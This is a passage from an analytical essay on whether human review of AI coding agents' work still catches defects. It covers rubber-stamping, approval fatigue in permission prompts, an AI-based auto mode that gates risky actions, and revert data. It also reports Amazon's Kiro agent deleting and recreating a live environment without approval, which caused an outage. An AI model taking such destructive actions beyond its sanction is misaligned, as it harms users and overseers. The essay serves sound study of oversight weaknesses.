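| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, mid-2025 | No human review | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, early 2026 | No human review | near 14% | about 14% |

The share of people's pull requests that go unreviewed ranges from 14 to 75 percent across studies. A range that wide must come mainly from differences in which projects the researchers sampled and what they counted. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories and found that humans visibly took part in about 30 percent of each group. A single snapshot from 2025 can't show a trend over time, so it can't support the blog's claim that human review is disappearing.

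The only trend in the table, however, is toward more human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen close to the share for pull requests written by people. Developers may have become more careful, or agents may have spread to projects with stricter rules.

The same researchers also found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. For 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, only that developer had examined the work.

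### Public repositories and companies

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that its full dataset has 932,791 agent pull requests in 116,211 repositories, involving 72,189 developers. Only 3.6 percent of the pull requests went to repositories with more than 100 stars. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the rest include abandoned and single-author projects, where a missing review doesn't indicate how busy reviewers are.

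Most researchers exclude less popular repositories for this reason, but a few very active repositories can still dominate the remaining data. *CodeHealth* drew 19,403 pull requests from the popular group, and one repository supplied 39.3 percent of them, or about 7,600. Without that repository, the unreviewed share would fall from 61 percent to 50 percent if none of its pull requests had a review, or rise to 79 percent if all of them did.

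Companies can also require approvals, which few public projects do for agents' contributions. Russo found a written policy on agents' contributions in only 7 of 316 repositories. If a company requires an approval for every merge, nearly every pull request will have one, however closely anyone reads it. Review at companies may therefore be more common than public data suggests, but less thorough than company data suggests.

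Methods designed for public projects can also give misleading results inside a company. Duma and colleagues count only comments as review. By that rule, about 21 percent of pull requests at the company with the mandate had human review in April 2026, instead of the 68 percent the company recorded. Nearly all of the difference comes from pull requests that were approved without comment.

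## Rubber-stamping and how to recognise it

Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled at the company with the mandate, but this alone doesn't show *rubber-stamping*. A reviewer rubber-stamps when she is nearly as likely to approve a change with a serious defect as one without, even though she could have found the defect by reading the change properly. A serious defect, such as an invoice list sorted by the wrong date, is one that would make the team refuse to merge the change if they knew about it.

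By this definition, a reviewer can rubber-stamp without approving everything. Suppose she rejects one change in 20 because it is too long or has a vague title. If the changes she rejects are no more likely to be defective than the ones she approves, the team learns nothing about defects from her approval.

### Similar cases that are not rubber-stamping

A reviewer who lacks skill or knowledge, such as the colleague who doesn't know which invoice date is right, may also approve good and bad changes alike. Unlike a rubber-stamper, he wouldn't catch more defects by slowing down. To tell which problem a reviewer has, a team can ask them to look for faults in similar changes with known defects, and give them plenty of time. If they now find kinds of defects they used to miss, they have the skill.

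Light review of low-risk changes also differs from rubber-stamping, because the reviewer matches her effort to what could go wrong. She might spend five seconds on a spelling correction and an hour on a tax calculation. She will miss some defects in the spelling corrections, but few will be serious. She would be rubber-stamping if she gave the tax calculation five seconds too.

An engineer may also rely on checks she knows work. Suppose her team has found that its automated tests catch 15 of every 20 serious defects. If she approves whatever passes, she approves only five of every 20 defective changes, so her approval depends heavily on what the changes contain. But many projects already block changes that fail their tests, so she decides only on changes that have passed. If she approves all of those, her decision adds nothing to the protection the tests already provide.

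### Why approval rates can't show it

Suppose 1,000 changes arrive and 20 have serious defects. A careful reviewer blocks 42 changes, including 12 of the 20 defective ones. Another reviewer blocks 42 at random:

| | Careful reviewer | Random blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes blocked, of 20 | 12 | 0.84 on average |
| Sound changes blocked, of 980 | 30 | about 41 |
| Approval rate for defective changes | 40% | 95.8% |
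| Approval rate for sound changes | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Approval rate for all changes | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Serious defects merged | 8 | about 19 |

The overall rates match because defective changes make up only 2 percent of the total, so even a large difference in how the two reviewers treat them moves the overall rate by about one percentage point. The careful reviewer offsets that difference by blocking slightly fewer sound changes.

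Counting rejections has the same weakness, because a reviewer who rejects pull requests at random can send back as many as a careful one. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026), an engineer whose company sells tools for merging code, writes that he is now proud of how many pull requests he sends back.

### Planted defects and second readings

A team can tell the careful reviewer from the random blocker by planting defects in changes and removing them before the changes merge. Of ten planted defects, the careful reviewer would catch six on average, and the random blocker would usually catch none. The careful reviewer has about a 0.2 percent chance of catching fewer than two, and the random blocker has about a 0.7 percent chance of catching more than two. The team also needs to count how many sound changes each person blocks, because someone who blocked everything would catch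 all ten defects.

A test with planted defects shows only how well a reviewer catches the kind of defect the team plants. Obvious bugs are easy to invent, but a reviewer who catches them may still miss that an agent misunderstood the request. She may also read more carefully if she knows about the test.

Another method is to have a second person review a random sample of changes without knowing the first verdict. This works poorly if the sample contains only approved changes. In 100 approvals, the careful reviewer would have missed 0.8 serious defects on average, and the one who blocks at random would have missed two. A second reader who catches 60 percent of defects would find about 0.5 in the careful reviewer's approvals and 1.2 in the other's. That difference is too small to judge anyone by.

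Rereading the 42 blocked changes is much more informative, because 12 of those blocked by the careful reviewer have serious defects, compared with about one of those blocked by the random blocker. But a reviewer who approves everything leaves no blocked changes to reread, so the team would have to plant defects or reread a very large number of approvals.

The choice of second reader matters too. *Errors in visual search* reports experiments in which people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so a second look had a good chance of finding them. When targets were hard to see, people tended to miss the same ones repeatedly. By analogy, a second reader from the same team could catch a typing error that the first missed, but both may miss the wrong invoice date.

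### Trusting a machine that is usually right

A careful engineer can start rubber-stamping without deciding to. Psychologists who study automation describe two ways this could happen. *Automation complacency* is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. *Automation bias* is acting on a machine's advice instead of checking other available information.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer with parallel agents is in this position whenever she writes instructions for one agent while another's finished change awaits her review. The vehicle operators who failed to notice an aircraft in need were also dividing their attention, although they had no finished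 work to approve.

Automation bias is more likely to affect the reading itself. If an AI reviewer has left no comments, an engineer may take that as evidence the change is sound and stop looking. She may also ask for an unnecessary correction because the AI reviewer suggested it. Passing tests, which a green CI badge indicates, can have a similar effect. Danjou describes the instinct when a queue grows as "Skim more, approve more, trust the green CI badge."

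Some of this trust is reasonable. If an agent's changes are nearly always correct, an engineer with other work to do should check them less closely than she would check a beginner's. The trust becomes a problem when she checks so little that she wouldn't notice the agent getting worse.

### Missing what is rarely there

People also overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

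Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30 percent of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in an airport-security game with 78 illegal items in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Thirty items each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches, and players found those only 27 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. When an item appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, players found it 92 percent of the time. Players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which could explain part of the difference.

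People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory measures these separately, calling the ability to tell targets apart *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence required the *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change.

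The careful reviewer in the earlier example catches 60 percent of serious defects and blocks 3.1 percent of sound changes. In the standard model, which assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, if she raised her criterion by half a standard deviation, she would catch 40 percent of serious defects and block 0.9 percent of sound changes. If she raised it by two standard deviations instead, she would catch only 4 percent of serious defects and approve nearly every other change. She would then meet the definition of rubber-stamping, even though she could still tell defective changes from sound ones as well as before.

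People may also give up too early or stop paying attention. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which a second threshold sets how long each person searches before deciding that nothing is there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

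There is less evidence that time pressure worsens the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments with no time limit, a limit of 8 to 12 seconds, and a limit under six seconds. They suggest that researchers who impose short limits may also use easier displays, which would hide any effect of the limit. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the combination of speed, accuracy and expectations about rarity as underexplored. A reviewer with three minutes for a change that takes ten to read will still miss defects in the part she doesn't reach, whatever her criterion.

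### What happens as agents improve

If these results apply to code, better agents make human review less effective, because reviewers meet fewer defects and catch a smaller share of them. Suppose agents improve until the number of changes with serious defects falls from 20 to 2 per 1,000, and the careful reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 40 percent. She then catches 0.8 defects per 1,000 changes instead of 12. At ten minutes a change, she spends about 208 hours reading for each defect she catches, up from 14.

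Each change is still safer on average, because only 1.2 serious defects per 1,000 changes get past her instead of eight. The same holds for Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, where participants would have missed 35 targets per 1,000 displays when targets were common and three when they were rare. The number of missed defects rises only if agents also produce many more changes. If they wrote ten times as many, 20 defects would arrive as before, but 12 would get past her instead of eight.

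### How well the laboratory findings transfer to code

The rate of 20 defects in 1,000 changes, or 2 percent, is at the lower end of the range researchers have studied most. Most low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays. They also found that professionals were no less affected than novices, which suggests that experience wouldn't protect engineers.

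But reviewing code is mostly reasoning, whereas someone searching for a tool knows what tools look like and decides within seconds. A code reviewer may not know what the defect will be, and may have to compare several files or recall a customer's request to find it. She also finds plenty of minor faults, such as unclear names. This may keep her attention on the code, though players in the airport game often found common items and still missed the rare ones.

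The effect was larger in experiments that told participants after each display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they got such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline items as targets. Code reviewers usually learn about a missed defect weeks later, if at all, so the effect may be weaker in code review. But radiologists don't normally get immediate feedback either, and they still missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic.

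The size of the laboratory effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified for the analysis had enough data to include.

If the effect applies to code, it may be hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the images increased detection no more than having two people read them. Planting defects may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers than for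 making them more alert.

A direct test would give reviewers the same defective changes twice, once in a batch where half the changes are defective and once in a batch where one in 50 is. The closest large experiment on coding agents used permission prompts.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is a coding agent's request for approval before it takes an action, such as running a command. Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions showed these prompts by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts and warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

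The 97 percent approval rate for commands doesn't by itself show that users are rubber-stamping. If 97 in 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve about that share. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything. But a user can reject a plan simply because she wants something else, while spotting a dangerous command requires understanding what it does.

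Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with what amounts to a planted defect. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

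Applying the definition also requires knowing how often the testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command, so they were paying some attention. After 50 prompts, they refused 5 percent of dangerous commands, against the assumed 3 percent of harmless ones, which is very close to rubber-stamping.

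Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how carefully any individual read the prompts. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or everyone may have read about one prompt in seven. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers may have been careless because they had little to lose and weren't working on their own code, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

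Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with *auto mode*, in which an AI model decides whether to allow each risky action. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In an earlier test on real data, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its decisions therefore depend strongly on the action, as the definition requires of a reviewer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

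Approval prompts are only partly comparable to pull requests. A prompt interrupts other work, usually concerns one command, and may be one of hundreds that day. A pull request contains a finished change, which the engineer opens as a separate task. Reflexive approval therefore seems less likely for a single pull request than for a prompt, but the difference shrinks when an engineer gets a new pull request every few minutes.

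Many users stop approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A user who switches them off isn't rubber-stamping, because he no longer gives approvals that others could mistake for review.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Users who approve fewer steps may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). About 20 percent of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 or more sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

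CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* quotes Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users let Claude run and intervene "only when needed." This is a plausible way to supervise an agent, since someone who has watched hundreds of sessions may notice that an agent is going wrong sooner than a beginner who reads each command in isolation, and she saves her attention for the steps that need it.

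The interruption rate has the same limitation as the approval rate, however. It shows how often people step in, but not whether they do so at the right time. To support Anthropic's interpretation, researchers would have to compare how often users interrupt agents making serious mistakes with how often they interrupt agents working well. Some of the increase may also come from a change in how people stop the agent. Someone who approves each action can refuse the next one, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt. The Greek Courier's reprint adds that part of the move to automatic approval may come from users setting up the product the way they like it.

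An engineer also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. That is realistic with one session, but not with seven. Danjou runs seven Claude sessions in parallel and writes that he is "producing more and reviewing worse at the same time." With background agents, engineers intervene mainly by reviewing the result.

### Forty approvals a day

If an engineer approves 40 changes a day and spends two hours on review, each change gets an average of three minutes. At 61 lines per change, the median at the company with the mandate, she would have to read 1,220 lines an hour. That pace suggests that she isn't reading most of the changes closely. Her results would still look excellent if all the changes passed their tests and nobody had had to revert one in the past month.

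The lack of reverts is weak evidence that her reviews catch serious defects. She approves 800 changes in 20 working days. If none are reverted, one can be 95 percent confident only that the underlying revert rate is below about 0.37 percent. If only one serious defect in five leads to a revert, up to about 1.9 percent of the changes she approves could have serious defects. That is almost the same rate as in the earlier example's 1,000 changes before review.

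Her record may also be good for reasons unrelated to her review. The agents may rarely make serious mistakes, or the tests may catch nearly all of them. Danjou argues that basic correctness tends to be fine if the tests pass, and that people should spend their time asking whether a change is the right approach. He would merge some routine changes automatically. If most of the 40 are routine updates that her team has chosen to check lightly, three minutes may be more than they need. Three minutes may also be enough if she already knows the code from following the agents' work.

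To find out whether she is rubber-stamping, her team would have to plant defects that pass the tests, because she never has to judge changes that fail them. Some of the planted changes should work as written but take the wrong approach, such as sorting an invoice list by the wrong date. If she approves the planted changes as readily as everything else, she is rubber-stamping, even if no customer has been harmed so far. Her team could then send her fewer changes, or openly approve routine ones based on the tests alone instead of in her name. She isn't rubber-stamping if she catches most of the defects that she could recognize with more time, however fast she works.

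## Whether lighter review lets more defects through

Parallel agents could lead to more defects in finished software by giving each reviewer more changes to check. The argument is that she then reads less of each change and catches fewer defects, and the ones she misses reach users.

The first step fits what happened at the company with the doubling mandate, where the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half. The effect of the second step depends on how many defects reviewers caught before. If they caught 30 percent and a growing queue cut that to 15 percent, the share they miss would rise from 70 to 85 percent, so about a fifth more defects would get past them per change. If the catch rate instead fell from 80 to 40 percent, the share they miss would triple, from 20 to 60 percent. In the older studies at Microsoft and Google, review comments rarely pointed out bugs,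 which suggests that ordinary review is closer to the first case, although neither study measured a catch rate.

The third step assumes that nothing else changes. In the 30 percent case, agents could offset the lighter review by putting 18 percent fewer defects into each change, and better tests could have the same effect. But users are exposed to the total number of defects, which can grow even if the number per change doesn't. If there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, as at that company, and agents and tests didn't improve, 3.8 times as many defects would get past reviewers.

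### How five agents' changes held up after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. The data came from projects in AIDev with more than 100 stars and covered December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged pull request, the study collected the next 90 days of commits to the file that the pull request changed most. Kraishan counted the pull request as reverted if any of those commit messages described a revert.

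| Author | Median changed lines | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert odds that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Codex's odds were half as high as people's, and Devin's were 1.31 times as high.

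Kraishan also searched 1.35 million added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns associated with eight kinds of security weakness, such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Among agents, the rate ranged from 1.6 percent for Cursor to 9.5 percent for Claude Code, but Claude Code's pull requests were much longer, and this part of the analysis included only 241 of them. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. A matching pattern doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code, and a pattern search can't find a flaw that depends on context, such as an invoice page that shows one customer's invoices to another.

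On maintainability, Codex left fewer "TODO" markers and overlong lines than people did. Claude Code nested its logic a median of four levels deep, compared with three for every other group.

The last measure was *churn*, which Kraishan defined as the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people, mostly because its pull requests were longer. At the median lengths of 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people, these rates work out to about 2.5 and 2.8 follow-up commits per pull request. Follow-up commits may also be ordinary development rather than fixes for defects.

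Kraishan concludes that the feared debt "has not materialized on these measures within this window." The evidence for Codex's low revert rate is weaker than the large sample suggests. The revert comparison used 23,248 agent pull requests, but the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that contained only 9,750 agent pull requests. At least 58 percent of the agents' changes therefore came from projects with no human changes to compare them with. A project that rarely reverts anything, or that describes its reverts in other words, would make its agent's revert rate look low. Counting reverts by file also distorts the results, because reverting an unrelated change to a frequently edited file would count against every recent pull request that had changed that file more than any other file.

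The review records don't show that lighter review led to more reverts. They cover 5.4 percent of Codex's pull requests and 51.2 percent of Copilot's, with the other agents in between. They don't cover any pull requests written by people. Codex has the least recorded review of any agent and the fewest reverts. Copilot's pull requests got the most scrutiny, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, yet projects reverted them about as often as people's.

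That comparison can't settle the question, because Codex users may have reviewed the code before opening the pull request. Projects also merged fewer than half of Copilot's pull requests. If reviewers rejected the worst ones, the revert rate covers only the better ones, and it might have been much higher if projects had merged them all.

### How much tests can catch

If reviewers read less, automated tests have to catch more. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, dating from January 2025 to April 2026. Among changes of the same size in the same project, the odds that a pull request changed any tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Agents more often added tests, while people more often modified or deleted existing ones.

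More tests didn't mean that tests ran more of the new code. The researchers measured *code coverage*, the share of the code that runs during testing, in the 95 projects they could build and found no difference between changes made with and without an agent.

Test coverage can also be low to begin with. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 agent pull requests, in which existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the added lines in Java and only 27 percent in Python. When agents changed both code and tests, the new tests raised coverage in 36 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. A reviewer or a user would have to find any defects in the lines that no test runs.

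A test can also run a line without checking that the result is right. If an agent misreads a request, it may write a test that confirms its misreading. For example, an agent that wrongly sorts invoices by issue date could add a test for issue-date order, and the test would pass. Milanese and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior. The agents did worst on these because they relied on test failures to find what to fix. Tests are therefore a poor substitute for review when the agent has misunderstood the request.

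### Flat revert rates at the company with the mandate

At the company with the doubling mandate, review coverage fell, but reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests. The researchers also found no increase in that share when individual developers started using AI tools. They checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the one or two weeks after a merge, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

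These results are better evidence against a sudden, large rise in defects than against a smaller one, partly because growth in merged pull requests lowers the share of reverts. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests in a month and reverts two of them two months later. If it merges 130 pull requests in that later month, the reverts equal about 1.5 percent of that month's merges instead of 2 percent, even though the code is no better.

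Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. By He and colleagues' estimates, pull requests per developer had grown 1.8-fold by April 2026, reverts 1.4-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. As a share of all pull requests, reverts therefore fell by about a fifth while bug fixes rose by more than 40 percent. Agents may have let developers clear a backlog of old bugs. Alternatively, the new code may have had more faults, and asking an agent for a repair may have become easier than undoing the change. Without issue-tracker data, the researchers could not determine which explanation was right. They also classified pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which may have made bug fixes easier to recognize.

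Security flaws and rare failures can stay hidden for longer than the period any of these measures covers. In November 2026, an outage disrupted Microsoft's Outlook and Teams. According to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), Microsoft traced the outage to a faulty fix it had shipped in July, which made servers lock up only under a certain kind of load. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The fix had been in use worldwide for more than three months, so a 90-day count of reverts would have recorded it as a success.

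### Slow decline in the design

Code can also become harder to change even if it never fails. The best-known evidence on this comes from an earlier generation of tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't adopted Cursor.

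In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from *static analysis*, which inspects code for likely problems without running it, rose by 30 percent and stayed high. Code complexity rose by 41 percent. In a further model, the accumulated warnings and complexity were associated with slower development later.

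Projects with more code tend to have more warnings, so growth alone may explain part of the 30 percent. The rise in complexity is harder to explain this way, because it remained significant after the researchers accounted for each project's pace of development. But He and colleagues didn't measure review, so their Cursor study can't show whether closer review would have prevented the decline. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, and many probably had little review before Cursor either. The percentages shouldn't be applied to today's background agents, because models have improved greatly since the study and people used Cursor mostly in interactive sessions.

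The Cursor study's results also don't contradict Kraishan's, because Kraishan judged the added lines of each pull request, while the Cursor study judged whole projects. Each change can look tidy and the program can still end up with four different ways of sorting invoices. A reviewer would notice this only if she remembered the earlier ones.

Research from 2026 on later maintenance is divided. He and colleagues cite one study in which agents' code churned more and another that found AI-generated code adding to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to build on. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, which found that files generated by agents got less frequent maintenance than files written by people. That could mean the agents'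 files worked well, that they were unimportant, or that nobody understood them well enough to change them. High and low churn can therefore both be signs of trouble, and neither is very informative without a record of why people made each later change.

### The Amazon outages

Outages measure harm to users more directly, and in early 2026 several news reports linked outages at Amazon to AI-assisted changes. The reports agree on fairly little, and none describes an overloaded reviewer approving an agent's faulty pull request.

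The first case is an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Particle News, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a live problem. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, causing the outage, which lasted about 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that no second person had approved the change. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

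In a statement published in February, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It said the incident interrupted one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident, but in its statement Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

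Amazon did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems afterwards. If the employees' account is right, nobody reviewed the agent's actions, which bypassed pull requests. The incident shows what an agent with broad permissions can do unchecked, but it is not evidence of whether busy reviewers miss more defects.

The second case is a run of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week. An internal document prepared for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

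NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* describes two of the incidents, based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. According to the documents, the company's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. There is no mention of AI in the reported details of this second outage.

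Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributed even this incident to its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too widely.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless attributes the outages to "inadequate review of AI-generated code." The published details don't support this. They describe bad advice to a person in one outage and a skipped approval in the other. A more careful reader might have caught either mistake, but no account describes a reviewer who saw the change and missed the fault.

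Job cuts are another possible cause. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and that several engineers blamed the cuts for a rise in urgent incidents. Amazon disputes this. Outsiders can't check either account. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register, which reported that Amazon still said it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but had provided no data for independent analysis.

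Even a reliable list of outages involving AI would be hard to interpret. If agents help write most of a company's changes, they will also help write most of its faulty ones, even if they are no more error-prone than people. To tell whether they are, one would need to compare the number of outages per change for changes made with and without agents, on a similar mix of tasks.

### Separating the agent, the reviewer and the task

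The mix of tasks alone could produce differences as large as those between Codex and Devin. Suppose two agents are equally good, reviewers read their changes equally closely, and teams revert 4 percent of routine changes and 16 percent of new features. If the first agent does 80 percent routine work and 20 percent new features, and the second does the reverse, teams will revert 6.4 percent of the first agent's changes and 13.6 percent of the second's. Kraishan found 6.1 percent for Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin.

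Reviewers' attention depends on the task as well. If they spend longer on riskier changes, the changes that get the most review may still have the most defects afterward. A researcher who compared changes without knowing the task could conclude that review causes defects. For the same reason, a company can review its safest changes less and see no rise in reverts, even if the same cut would cause harm on riskier changes. The company with the mandate may have done this when it began to approve some changes automatically. Its flat revert rate can't show what would happen if it extended automatic approval to riskier code.

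Choosing at random which changes a person reads would separate these effects. A company that already approves some changes automatically could send a random half of them to a careful reviewer, then count the serious defects discovered in each half in the year after merging. Both halves would contain the same mix of agents and tasks. If 2 percent of the changes have a serious defect and the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, 2 percent of the unread half and 0.8 percent of the read half would still be defective after merging. About 1,500 changes in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference if every remaining defect were later discovered. If only one in five were, the company would need about 7,600 in each. The company with the mandate averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the study period, so a firm of its size could collect enough changes within a few months if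 it automatically approved a large enough share.

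## Understanding debt and how it accumulates

*Understanding debt* is the accumulated gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. A team can have it even when its code is tidy and few changes are reverted. Suppose agents wrote most of a company's billing software, the tests pass, and customers have no complaints. Then the government changes a tax rule, and nobody at the company knows which parts of the program depend on the old rule. The gap may have existed for months, but it caused little trouble until somebody had to change the code.

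### What counts as understanding debt

Understanding debt is separate from technical debt, which comes from shortcuts in the code. A program can be clean without anyone understanding it, or messy with a maintainer who knows all its quirks. *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2026) argues that AI makes technical debt grow faster, because companies that add software quickly can tangle their systems together. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), thinks AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, even as people understand less of the result. If she is right, managers will be less able than they used to be to judge from tidy code whether a team knows its system.

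Understanding debt also differs from a loss of skill. An engineer who has forgotten how to debug has that weakness in every job, whereas understanding debt concerns one system and the people responsible for it. An engineer can be an excellent programmer and still know nothing about the billing code her agents wrote last week.

No engineer at a large company understands all of its software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, points out that gaps in one person's knowledge are harmless if a teammate has the missing knowledge and the team can get it when needed. These gaps become debt when the team has nobody to turn to for that knowledge, so a team can go into debt without changing any code, for example when the only person who understands the tax calculation resigns.

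### From Naur's theory to comprehension debt

The idea is older than AI coding tools. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, rather than to produce the program itself. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Barn and Clark explain that someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

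Naur considers a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may still produce useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they ask for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding the theory, but not from documentation alone, according to Barn and Clark's account. Naur assumed that programmers build the theory as they build the program, but with background agents, a team can release a program whose theory no person ever had.

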